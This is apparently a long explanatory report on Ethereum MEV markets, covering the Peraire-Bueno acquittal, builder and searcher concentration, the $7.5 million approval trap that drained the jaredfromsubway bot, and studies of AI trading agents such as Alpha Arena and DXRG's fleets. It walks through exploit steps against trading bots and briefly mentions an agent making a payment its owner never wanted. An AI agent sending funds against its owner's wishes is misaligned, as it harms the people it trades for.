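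The brothers' first trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both because prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. The bait transactions were not promises to the bots, since putting a transaction in the mempool doesn't commit anyone to including it in a block. The relay never checked the false fields, so they didn't affect what it did. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes Clarke's description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and compares her reasoning with the decision in Eisenberg's case.

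These rulings don't make every exploit legal. Clarke decided only whether the evidence supported the charges and left open whether the brothers had committed other crimes. Prosecutors still bring cases over exploited software flaws. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* describes a trial in which the defence disputed who had carried out the theft. The brothers' position also differs from that of attackers who deceive people, such as Drift's attackers, who tricked its administrators into approving fraudulent transactions. Neither ruling settles whether it is fraud to trick an AI agent into sending money.

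A trading bot therefore can't count on the law to protect it when it relies on a guess about someone else's next trade. The Peraire-Bueno case also took about two and a half years from indictment to acquittal, and the bots' owners recovered nothing from it.

### Thefts and bad trades

Large thefts attract the most elaborate rescues, but size alone doesn't determine who gets help:

| Loss in 2026 | Amount | Frozen or returned | Repayment by others |
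|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | $6.36 billion | 42% | Binance covered customers' losses |
| Drift theft | $295.4 million | 3% | About 1% available in October |
| Kelp theft | $292 million | 24%, excluding seized collateral | Token fully backed again |
| Swap through Aave | $50.4 million | None reported | 0.2%, promised by Aave |
| Grok-linked theft | About $175,000 | 80% | None reported |
| Bankr theft | $150,000 to $440,000 | None reported | Full repayment promised |

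The user who made the Aave swap lost over a hundred times as much as Bankr's users but was offered only a refund of the fee. Unlike them, the Aave user had signed the order and, according to Aave, accepted a warning. An issuer or a council that reversed such a trade would have to take money from people who had traded within the rules. Reversing most sandwich attacks would raise the same problem, and the average victim loses less than $100, too little to justify an investigation.

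There are partial exceptions. CoW DAO found that a solver owed a trader money for a poorly executed order, because the solver had broken the protocol's rules. A mistaken transfer such as Lobstar Wilde's falls between a theft and a bad trade, since the agent authorised the payment but its owner never wanted it.

The thefts in the table also received unusual attention. TRM Labs counted 207 attacks in the first half of 2026, with total losses of about $972 million (Fortune, 2026). Drift and Kelp account for roughly 60% of that, so the other attacks averaged about $1.9 million. Victims of those other attacks were probably less likely to get help from other companies, although TRM's totals don't show how much was recovered.

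The losses people reverse are rarely the kind that a money pump would cause, which matters for the claim about coherence. The agent accepts each trade in a money pump, so the losses would look like ordinary bad trades and would almost certainly stand. Stolen and refunded money can still distort an agent's record. For example, if Bankr repays a user's wallet, a researcher who looks only at the wallet's balance could mistake the refund for a trading profit.

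## Concentration among those who extract value

Most traders who lose money to MEV trade for reasons unrelated to it. Searchers and builders trade to capture that money, and they have to outbid each other for it. A few firms now win most of the bidding. If market pressure makes agents more coherent, the effect should be easiest to find among these firms.

### How bidding passes the profit upward

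Suppose a price gap between Uniswap and Binance is worth $100 to the fastest searcher and $90 to the next fastest. The slower searcher can pay a builder up to $90 for the first trade in the pool, so the faster one must offer slightly more and keeps just under $10. Builders then compete in the same way for the validator's slot. If one builder's transactions pay it 1 ETH and its closest rival has a block worth 0.95 ETH, the rival can offer the validator up to 0.95 ETH, and the winner keeps about 0.05 ETH. The validator usually gets the largest share because nobody else can propose a block in that slot.

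How much of the profit a firm keeps depends on its lead over the next-best bidder. A mediocre searcher could keep almost all the profit from a trade that only it knew about, whereas two excellent searchers with the same speed would bid nearly all of it away.

Bidders can't always see what their rivals offer, so they sometimes pay more than they need to. *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes how one relay, UltraSound, lowers the winning builder's bid to just above the second-best bid and refunds part of the difference.

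Validators received $1.36 billion from these auctions between the start of 2024 and August 2026, and builders retained $404 million, according to Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*. That gives validators about 77% of what reached the builders. The builders' true profit is smaller, because they later refund some of the money to the searchers and apps that send them orders. (The analysis comes from Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in the parent company of Titan, the largest builder.)

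### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is market share, usually the percentage of blocks a builder wins. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) combines all the shares into one number by squaring each percentage and adding the results:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Rated's *PBS Landscape* gave these shares for roughly a day in June 2026:

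| Builder | Share of blocks | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 50.57% | 2,557 |
| BuilderNet | 29.90% | 894 |
| Quasar | 15.50% | 240 |
| All others | 4.03% | 3 |
| HHI | | About 3,700 |

This is as concentrated as a market with 2.7 equal builders. The result depends on what counts as one firm. BuilderNet is a network whose operators share orders, and treating it as three equal builders would lower the HHI to about 3,100.

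Neither measure shows why a firm wins, so a researcher interested in selection also needs to know how much profit firms keep after their bids, and which firms enter and leave. Each measure has an innocent explanation as well:

| Finding | How selection could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A high market share | Better builders win more blocks | A builder pays validators more than its blocks are worth |
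| A rising HHI | A few good firms displace many weak ones | Firms merge, or orders flow to whoever is already large |
| High profit after bids | A firm has a lasting lead in skill | A firm has orders that its rivals never see |
| Many exits | Weak firms run out of money | Owners change wallets or business plans |

### Builders since 2022

Builder concentration rose quickly and then stayed high while the leading firms changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, give the first and third sets of shares below, and Öz and colleagues give the second. The HHI values follow from the shares:

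| Period | Largest builders | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | None above 20% | At most 2,000 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | Beaverbuild 35%, rsync 23%, Titan 23% | About 2,300 |
| September 2024 | Titan and Beaverbuild 88% together | Over 3,800 |
| June 2026 | Titan 51%, BuilderNet 30%, Quasar 16% | About 3,700 |

For the second period, Öz and colleagues examined 1.19 million blocks. They added up what each block's transactions paid the builder, then subtracted refunds and the payment to the validator. The last column below is calculated from their totals and ignores payments to relays:

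| Builder | Profit | Margin on the average block | Share of total block value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaverbuild | 7,342 ETH | 5.4% | 13% |
| rsync | 1,680 ETH | 3.3% | 5% |
| Titan | 6,084 ETH | 1.0% | 22% |

Titan made almost nothing on most blocks and a great deal on a few, so it had the lowest average margin of the three but the largest share of total value. It depended on outside firms for its best orders, which arrived irregularly.

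Öz and colleagues found that builders with more varied orders won more blocks, while those with exclusive orders made more profit. Orders sent privately to builders supplied 67% of block value but used 20% of the gas. The researchers describe a "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which builders need exclusive orders to make money but get them only after they win enough blocks.

Zhang and colleagues measured exclusivity across 164,249 streams of transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. They compared the share of a stream's payments that went to each builder (*p*ᵢ) with that builder's share of the market (*q*ᵢ):

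exclusivity = Σ *p*ᵢ × log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

A stream scores zero if it pays every builder in proportion to its market share. If a stream pays only one builder, its score is higher when that builder is smaller, because chance is a less likely explanation. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 for a builder with half the market and 3.0 for one with 5%. The researchers then weighted the score by the total payment and found 75 exclusive streams, which supplied 71% of builders' trading revenue.

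Because of the weighting, a very large stream with a moderate preference for one builder can score as high as a small stream that uses only one. The 71% therefore probably overstates how much revenue was unavailable to rivals. Zhang and colleagues also found that the link between the leading builders' market share and their exclusive revenue weakened once those builders were dominant. They blame the auction's design, which gives large builders increasing advantages and makes entry hard.

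### Half the blocks, most of the surplus

By August 2026, Titan was building about half of Ethereum's blocks but collecting 80–85% of builders' surplus, which is what builders keep after paying validators. Titan's surplus was more than 80% of what it paid validators, compared with about 20% for most other builders. This amounted to roughly 44% of the value of Titan's blocks.

Rosenmayr and Samadi put Titan's surplus since 2024 at $211 million. If that total includes the roughly $34 million from the Aave swap of March 2026, about a sixth of it came from one user's mistake.

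Quasar shows how a new builder can gain market share without much profit. It first subsidised some of its blocks by paying validators more than the blocks were worth, then concentrated on blocks that earned it almost nothing. Around September 2025, builders were subsidising 70–82% of all blocks. By the following summer, over 80% of blocks were profitable again.

### Searchers between exchanges

The most detailed evidence on searchers concerns arbitrage between centralized and decentralized exchanges, which causes much of the LVR that liquidity providers suffer. Only the decentralized exchange half of each trade appears on the blockchain. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) estimated the other half from Binance prices. They valued each searcher's past trades at half-second intervals, from one second before the block's slot began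 to ten seconds after, and assumed that the searcher made its offsetting trades when the median return peaked. The peak came 0.5 seconds into the slot for the firm SCP and 1.5 seconds into it for the trading firm Wintermute.

By this method, 19 searchers made $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, before paying builders. Kayle and Shen are labels the researchers gave to unidentified searchers:

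| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Share paid | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | 66% | $24.3 million |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | 81% | $13.7 million |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | 57% | $12.3 million |
| Shen | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | 35% | $11.8 million |
| Other 15 | $44.9 million | $16.9 million | 38% | $28.0 million |

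Builders received 61% of the total. The three largest searchers had 73% of the revenue but only 56% of the profit. All these profit estimates are probably too high, because the researchers couldn't observe how much the searchers' own trades moved prices on Binance.

Newer figures are similar. Adrian's *Ethereum-Builder* reports that in a 30-day sample that the data firm Bitquery published in August 2026, arbitrageurs on Ethereum kept 41.3% of their surplus, while 49.3% went to builders and 9.4% to fees that the network destroys.

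The number of searchers also fell. In Wu and colleagues' data, 23 searchers accounted for nearly all the trading volume before October 2024. By early 2025, 11 were left, and three of them had 90% of the volume. One of the three, Kayle, had been a minor competitor until mid-2024. Strong selection would produce this pattern of exits and a small competitor's rise, but the records don't show why the others left.

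### Advantages other than skill

SCP also ran the builder Beaverbuild, and Wintermute ran rsync. Each sent many of its trades to its own builder, so part of what they "paid to builders" stayed within the same business. Wu and colleagues found that searchers tied to one builder usually had lower estimated margins than independent ones. One of them, which sent virtually all its trades to Titan, paid $353,000 to earn $173,000. The apparent loss may be due to refunds or revenue that the estimates missed.

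Exclusive orders can make a builder dominant even if its software is no better than its rivals'. Suppose two builders have the same public transactions, worth 0.5 ETH per block, and a searcher sends trades worth another 0.1 ETH to only one of them. That builder can win every block and keep up to 0.1 ETH from each. Its larger share of blocks then makes it the obvious choice for the next searcher who wants trades included quickly, so a small or accidental early lead could grow into a near-monopoly.

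Beaverbuild's recent history shows how much access to orders matters. In 2025, when it and Titan each had about 40% of the market, Beaverbuild closed its own builder and joined BuilderNet. Several of its best sources of orders then moved elsewhere. Orders from Maestro, a trading bot used through Telegram, began going preferentially to Titan in early 2026. Wintermute was probably sending its trades only to Titan by late 2025, and its own builder closed that December.

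These firms may have had good reasons to move. BuilderNet's operators have to use standard software without private improvements, and its secure hardware may make it slower. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis on the Flashbots forum, also emphasises how much faster builders' bidding has become. Builders therefore seem to be selected for speed, reliability and business relationships.

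These qualities are different from coherence. A bot that accepts a trade only when it expects to end up with more ether already has a simple, consistent goal. If all 23 searchers worked this way, differences in coherence could not explain why 12 of them disappeared.

A change in the rules could help show whether Titan leads because of skill or access to exclusive orders. *Boost+* (2026) proposes a block-building system intended to eliminate exclusive orders while still rewarding better algorithms. If Titan kept its lead under such a system, superior software would be a more convincing explanation. Ethereum's developers are testing a different change, which would remove the need for relays. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026), this should reduce censorship, but searchers could still send their trades to a single builder.

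### The theft from jaredfromsubway.eth

On 20 June 2026, the leading sandwich bot, which by one estimate had carried out about 70% of attacks on Ethereum, lost about $7.5 million to a trap. The bot had been active since early 2023. Reports by three security firms agree on the main steps:

1. The attacker created fake tokens that resembled wrapped versions of ether and dollar stablecoins, and pools in which trading them looked profitable.
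2. To trade a fake token, the bot had to grant its contract an approval, which is permission to take up to a set amount of the bot's real tokens. At first, the contract took the tokens as expected, which used up the approval, and the bot made a small real profit.
3. The attacker then placed a transaction ahead of the bot's trade in the same block, which switched the contract to a different mode. The contract now left the bot's tokens alone but still paid it a small profit. The approval stayed open.
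4. After the bot had granted enough approvals, the attacker used them in a single transaction to take 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2.04 million USDT.

Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* counted 423 approvals that the JaredFromSubway MEV bot granted in 42 transactions. The amount per approval rose from about 0.007 WETH to 92 WETH. The bot never checked whether an approval had been used and never cancelled one. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* found that 60 of the fake tokens still had live approvals at the end.

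Two details in the coverage are probably wrong. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) says the attacker set the trap over several weeks, but according to the block numbers in CertiK's report, the bot first traded the fake tokens about 21 hours before the theft. BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) gives a loss of $15 million, which is twice what BlockSec itself traced and comes from an X account that several analysts consider an impersonator.

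The theft resembles a money pump in that the bot accepted a series of trades that together left it much poorer. A money pump exploits circular preferences, so it works even on an agent that understands every trade. This bot wanted more ether throughout, and the theft succeeded because it wrongly assumed that each approval had been used. Checking for remaining approvals would have protected it without changing its preferences.

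In years of profitable trading, the bot had faced other searchers and tokens that mostly behaved as expected. Those conditions rewarded taking any trade that showed a gain, however small. The Block reports that in May 2026 the bot committed over $1.14 million of WETH to attack a swap worth a few dollars. The bot's attacker exploited this readiness to risk large sums for tiny profits.

Baited trades weren't new either. The Peraire-Bueno brothers had used them against sandwich bots in 2023, and *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey* describes other fake opportunities aimed at searchers. The bot had survived in a market where such traps were known but was still vulnerable to a new version.

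jaredfromsubway kept trading after the theft. In August, Rosenmayr and Samadi ranked it as the largest payer of priority fees on Ethereum over the previous 30 days. If it had taken 70% of the estimated $60 million that sandwich attacks cost traders in a year, and kept 5% of that, it would have earned about $2.1 million, so the theft would have cost it more than three years of sandwich profits. Its operator evidently had other funds, or made much more than this rough estimate.

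### AI models and the pressure on each side

These studies can't show whether AI models now compete as searchers, because they identify searchers by their contracts and trading patterns, which reveal little about who or what designed the strategy. A language model that needs seconds to respond would be too slow to choose individual trades in most of these contests. On rollups such as Base, many arbitrage contracts set the route and amount while the transaction executes, as *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* explains, so a model couldn't make those choices.

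A model could still write or tune the code beforehand. In that case, the market would be selecting among the model's programs, and a program's success would be little evidence of whether the model's own preferences were consistent.

The pressure on searchers is nonetheless severe. Wintermute kept $24.3 million on $74.8 billion of trades, or about 3.2 basis points, so a slightly slower connection or worse price could have wiped out its profit. The victim in the sandwich example lost 1% of the order, about 30 times Wintermute's margin, but could keep trading the same way, as many real victims did. An AI agent that swaps tokens for its owner is in the victim's position, and its owner may keep funding it for reasons unrelated to how well it trades.

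## Identifying AI agents' wallets and measuring their results

The signature on a blockchain transaction does not show whether a language model, a fixed program or a person chose the trade. Researchers who want to measure how well AI agents trade therefore need other evidence to identify the agents' wallets.

A model that operates a wallet may still be carrying out a person's decisions. In *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain*, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that answer questions, agents that follow instructions such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap", and agents that pursue a goal over many steps. They considered the last kind largely experimental. A bad trade by an agent that follows instructions may reflect its owner's judgement rather than the model's.

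### Five ways to find an agent

Each of the main ways to identify an agent includes some wallets it shouldn't and misses others:

| Evidence | Wrongly includes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own disclosure | Wallets whose trades a person chooses or signs | Agents with silent operators, or that trade from users' own wallets |
| A platform for launching agents | Chatbots and tokens with no trading agent behind them | Agents built elsewhere |
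| An on-chain registry | Placeholders and mass registrations | Agents that never register or that trade from an unlisted wallet |
| The type of account | People and fixed-rule bots with the same type | Agents with ordinary accounts |
| The timing of trades | Fixed-rule bots and people's scheduled orders | Agents that wait for instructions |

Disclosure by the operator is the best starting point because the operator knows what controls the wallet. But operators who sell a token linked to their agent have a reason to exaggerate the agent's autonomy.

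Launch platforms are weaker evidence. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) interviewed the teams behind two of them for *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals Protocol by September 2025, but its team said most were basic connections to outside services and few could do advanced trading. On ElizaOS, trading is an optional plugin, and outsiders can't see which plugins an agent uses.

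Account types would help identify agents if agents used distinctive ones. Virtuals gives each agent a wallet controlled by a unique token. Other developers could use smart accounts, which let an owner limit what an agent may do and revoke its authority, but few seem to. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to September 2026, found that only 2 of 560 relevant code repositories mentioned either of the two main standards for such accounts.

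There seem to be no published tests of how well the timing of trades identifies AI agents. A bot exploited three wallets on Base because they traded every two minutes. Those wallets were running a script, but a language model prompted every two minutes could produce the same pattern.

### What the agent registry contains

ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, was meant to make agents easier to identify and judge. It defines one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the first two on three networks up to 13 May 2026:

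| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 of the 173,473 registrations (7%) had a valid file that listed a service. On BNB Chain, 91% of the agents with usable descriptions advertised trading, but two templates accounted for 85% of those descriptions. A count of "trading agents" based on these files would consist mostly of copied descriptions.

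The wallet listed for an agent may also not be the one it trades from. The listed wallet is where the agent receives payments, and by default it is the owner's own address. A researcher who assumed that the agent trades from it could measure the owner's personal trades instead. Ownership is an unreliable guide too, because platforms register agents on behalf of others. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

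Registrations grew to 530,266 on 16 networks by 1 September, according to Shen and colleagues. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered about 1.2 agents each, which the researchers consider consistent with people creating many wallets hoping to receive free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered about 33 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would prevent the bulk registration seen on Avalanche but would not stop people from creating many wallets.

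Feedback does little to distinguish real agents from empty registrations, because an entry typically costs less than six cents, even on Ethereum. The registry for independent checks would be more useful, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the networks they studied. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also left it out because it lacked meaningful data. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. This would solve much of the identification problem if someone verified the links.

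These counts also bear on the claim that 250,000 AI agents are active on blockchains every day. That is nearly half the number of identities registered by September, and most of those probably had no working agent behind them. Shen and colleagues also counted payments on Base through x402, a system that lets agents pay for online services, and found only 7,079 paying addresses in about ten months, although their count misses payments that took other routes. Agents don't have to register or use x402, so the claim could still be true, but it needs definitions of "agent" and "active" before anyone relies on it.

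### Few agents that verifiably trade

Yu and colleagues started with over 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and classified 1,035 as trading or investment agents. They then examined 10 closely, favouring large projects and a variety of strategies, so the results don't estimate how common each type is.

Only three of the 10 projects (Axelrod, Eliza and Alpha Arena) actively traded pooled funds. Alpha Arena may not belong in this group, because the paper's table lists its money as its operator's. Two other projects put users' money into passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four projects had public wallets, but the researchers couldn't verify for any of the four that software had made the trades without a person signing them.

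Two of the authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. They also relied on interviews with the ElizaOS and Virtuals teams. These ties could make them more charitable toward the industry, and they do describe its problems as signs of an immature market, but their results are unfavorable to it.

### Treasuries gained while token holders lost

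The study also measured profits and losses at 11 projects on Solana. The projects' treasuries, which the agents were supposed to manage, were up $34.3 million at the end of February 2026. The 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' own tokens were down $191.7 million in total.

Token holders' gains and losses are very weak evidence of how well an agent traded. An agent's treasury holds other tokens, while the price of the agent's own token depends on demand for it. Axelrod's token peaked at a market value of $22.7 million, but the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while holders of its token gained $24.1 million.

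The total for holders also depends heavily on one project. The paper's averages imply that holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token lost about $166 million, or 86% of the net loss, although they made up only 1% of the wallets. One of these wallets lost $56.7 million, over a fifth of the token's peak market value, so it is unlikely to have belonged to an ordinary buyer.

The wallet may instead have belonged to the project, an exchange or a liquidity pool. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from changes in each wallet's daily balance, so their method can't distinguish a purchase from a transfer. If a wallet receives 10,000 free tokens at a price of $1 and sends them elsewhere at $3, the method records a $20,000 trading profit even though nobody traded. If the price falls before the tokens leave, the method records a loss.

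Transfers between wallets can also make gains look more concentrated. Suppose someone buys a token at $1, moves it to a second wallet at $3 and holds it until it falls to 50 cents. The method correctly calculates a total loss of 50 cents, but records a gain for the first wallet and a loss for the second. In the study, the top 1% of profitable wallets had 81.4% of all gains, which may partly reflect such transfers.

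The treasury figures can also hide losses from exploitation, because the method values each inferred trade at the token's median price for the day. If an agent overpays by 5% because of a sandwich attack, the study still records the median price. The $34.3 million also includes unrealized gains on small tokens that a treasury might not be able to sell at the quoted price.

The paper gives two figures for the holders' peak gains, $2.4 billion in its summary and $3.85 billion in its results. Eliza's holders alone gained $2.45 billion at their peak, so the lower figure may be for that project and the higher one for all 11. The paper also states that the market value of Vader AI's token exceeded 10,000 times its treasury, but the figures in its table give a ratio of about 5,200. These errors don't change the main finding, but they are reasons to recalculate the paper's numbers before using them.

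### Alpha Arena's single runs

Alpha Arena avoids much of the identification problem because its operator, the research firm Nof1, disclosed which model controlled each account. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each on 18 October 2025 and let them trade for 17 days without human input, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The models traded six popular cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that they could open a position to bet on a rise or a fall in price, hold it, or close it.

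ForkLog reported these final balances from Nof1's founder:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian instead puts GPT-5's loss at over 62%. The two reports may have used balances from different times, but GPT-5 came last in both.

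The six accounts lost about 30% overall, which is some evidence that these models traded badly under these conditions. The ranking is much less informative. After nine days, DeepSeek's account had grown to $22,031, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. If the contest had ended then, DeepSeek would have won with a gain of 120%, but its account lost more than half its value in the next eight days or so.

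A rough calculation shows how long a test would need to be. If an account's value typically moves by 10% a day, luck alone will typically move it by about 41% over 17 days (10% × √17), almost twice Qwen's gain. The number of days needed to distinguish skill from luck with reasonable confidence is about:

days = (2 × daily volatility / average daily gain)²

This comes to 1,600 days even for a model that gains an average of 0.5% a day, enough to multiply its money about sixfold in a year. Running the same model on many accounts at once would help less than it might seem, because copies that trade the same coins at the same time tend to make and lose money together.

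The next round had a different leader. ForkLog reported that GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third, and that on 8 December, with trading still under way, only Grok 4.2 was in profit. The models had also changed, so skill or luck alone may not explain the new order. Nof1 described the first season as exploratory and warned against treating it as a definitive ranking, according to *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*.

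A short run can tell researchers more about behaviour. The same article reports that GPT-5 and Gemini frequently reversed their positions, paying fees each time. They may have held inconsistent beliefs or been responding to new prices. Nof1 published the models' messages alongside their trades, so a researcher could check whether a model's stated forecast had changed before each reversal. The messages come from the operator, though, and Yu and colleagues could not independently verify that the models in Alpha Arena traded autonomously.

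### How to measure an agent's profit

An agent's balance is a poor measure of its trading because owners add and withdraw money. The profit over a period is:

profit = final value − starting value − deposits + withdrawals

Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and its owner later adds $3,000. It buys 2 ETH at $2,000 each and 2 more at $2,500, then sells 2 ETH at $2,600. The price of ETH ends at $2,200. If the first ETH bought counts as the first sold, as in Yu and colleagues' method, the result is:

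| Source | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Realized gain on the 2 ETH it sold | $1,200 |
| Unrealized loss on the 2 ETH it still holds | −$600 |
| Trading fees and gas | −$80 |
| Total | $520 |

The balance has risen from $10,000 to $13,520, an apparent gain of 35%, but the agent earned only $520, or 5.2% of its starting money. A report that included only realized gains would have shown more than twice that profit. If the owner also paid $600 to run the model, the agent lost money overall.

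Gifts, refunds and repayments after a theft should count as deposits. Unrealized profit should be calculated from the price the agent could get by selling its entire holding. Otherwise, a thinly traded token can create a huge fictional profit, as the COW pricing error did for a sandwich bot.

An agent's profit then needs a benchmark. Yu and colleagues compare the agents' tokens with SOL, Solana's currency, which fell by 54% from peak to trough while the tokens fell by 93% on average. That comparison is useful to someone choosing which token to hold, but it doesn't test the agents' trading. A fairer test would match each agent with human traders who started on the same date with similar amounts and traded the same tokens on the same network with similar risk. Finding those humans brings back the identification problem, because a wallet not labelled as an agent may still belong to a bot. Researchers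 would probably need volunteers who agreed to trade by hand.

The sample also has to include agents that failed. Shen and colleagues followed 275 AI-related tokens from April 2025, and 80 had stopped trading by September 2026. A study that began with the survivors would have missed 29% of the projects. Those 80 tokens made up only about 1% of the group's original market value, so leaving them out would barely change the group's total loss, but it could greatly change the result for a typical project. These are token prices, so they show that projects disappear but not how their agents traded. It is easier to keep every agent in the sample when a fleet trades from known accounts, as DXRG's did.

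### The cost of a visible wallet

Disclosing an agent's wallet makes its results easier to check but may make them worse. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen et al., 2026) studies algorithms that invest for a group of people and argues that such an algorithm is at a disadvantage whether or not outsiders can predict its trades.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a token will rise from $10 to $15 and is about to buy 500 tokens. An outsider who can run the same algorithm learns this at the same time. The outsider can buy first and wait for the predicted rise, or sandwich the algorithm's purchase. Private routing doesn't prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need to see the order.

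If this happened only once, the algorithm could protect itself by refusing to pay more than the current price. With repeated trades, an attacker can threaten to push the price above that limit every time, so that no order succeeds. If each trade is worth $100, the algorithm does better to loosen its limit and give up $20 each time than to have all later trades blocked. The researchers prove that an attacker can force a split like this in a simplified game. But blocking trades costs the attacker money, so the threat works only if the attacker can commit to it in advance, for example through a program on the blockchain.

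They also used Uniswap data from June 2024 to July 2025 to simulate an algorithm with perfect knowledge of future prices. Even a small leak, such as whether the algorithm would buy or sell next, let a front-runner take a significant part of its profit. But perfect forecasts are unusually valuable to copy. A copycat would gain little from an agent that forecasts as badly as most in Alpha Arena, but the agent would still be exposed to sandwich attacks.

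Yu and colleagues overstate what this work shows when they cite it as evidence that any agent with a public wallet is vulnerable to front-running. A public address reveals past trades, which help an attacker only if they make the next trade predictable. An agent that buys the same token every morning is at risk, while one that reacts to private information may not be. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that varying trades at random may offer some protection.

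Keeping the strategy secret creates the risk that an insider who knows the next trade will exploit the investors in the same way. All seven AI investment projects that Fábrega and colleagues list kept their strategies private. Allen and colleagues expect this to continue on blockchains, where investors lack the legal protections that limit such abuse in ordinary finance.

Researchers can avoid part of the trade-off by delaying disclosure. The operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of wallets before a test begins, then publish the addresses once trading has ended. The fingerprint would not reveal the addresses, so other traders could not use the list to target the agents during the test. Anyone could later check the published list against the fingerprint, so the operator could not quietly drop the agents that lost money.

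## How fleets of AI trading agents fared and what was corrected

DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds experimental financial systems, ran two large fleets of AI trading agents in 2026 and published results for both. It logged the input each model received before it acted, which makes it easier to trace a loss to its cause.

Two papers by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues cover the fleets. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (April 2026) describes how DXRG built and tested the first fleet. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (September 2026) adds that fleet's financial results and the record of a second fleet.

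### How the median agent lost half its stake

The first fleet traded in DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event on Base from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Owners put real ETH into 3,505 vaults, each traded by one agent, and every agent used the same Qwen3 model. About every five minutes, the harness (which DXRG calls the operating layer) showed the model the current prices, the vault's holdings and the owner's instructions. The model then had to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could change their instructions but couldn't place trades.

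The agents could trade only 12 memecoins created for the event, and they paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. At intervals, the token with the lowest market value was eliminated, and the ETH in its pool was used to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received compensation.

Only 16.2% of vaults finished in profit, and the median vault ended with 0.492 times its stake. Yet owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, or 92%. Every vault counts equally in the median, but larger vaults count for more in the 92%, so one large profitable vault can offset losses in many small ones. For example, if nine owners deposit 1 ETH each and get back 0.49 ETH, and a tenth deposits 11 ETH and gets back 14, the median owner loses about half, but the group withdraws 18.41 of its 20 ETH, or 92%.

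Withdrawals can also include ETH that the agents never spent. If the tenth owner had instead deposited 48 ETH and withdrawn it all unspent, the group would again have withdrawn about 92%. The papers don't break down results by deposit size, so they don't show which explanation matters more.

Only agents could trade in these pools, so no outside buyers brought in more ETH. One agent's profit had to come mostly from other agents, and fees left the group with a net loss. At about $2,100 per ETH, owners deposited roughly $10.5 million, and the agents traded about $20 million. Fees on that volume come to about $460,000, just over half the value of the ETH that owners didn't withdraw. Some of the rest may have stayed in the pools.

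Most of the median loss probably came from buying tokens that then fell, not from fees. An agent would have to swap its entire balance about 30 times to lose half of it to a 2.3% fee, but the fleet's total volume was only about twice its deposits. Fees could explain more of the median loss if the smaller vaults traded far more, relative to their deposits, than the larger ones.

The agents' similarity probably made this worse. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but they ran the same model on the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent. Agents that bought late in these rushes paid the highest prices. In another token, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

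The 16.2% is a poor measure of the model's trading ability because the agents were competing against copies of themselves in a market where the average ETH had to lose value.

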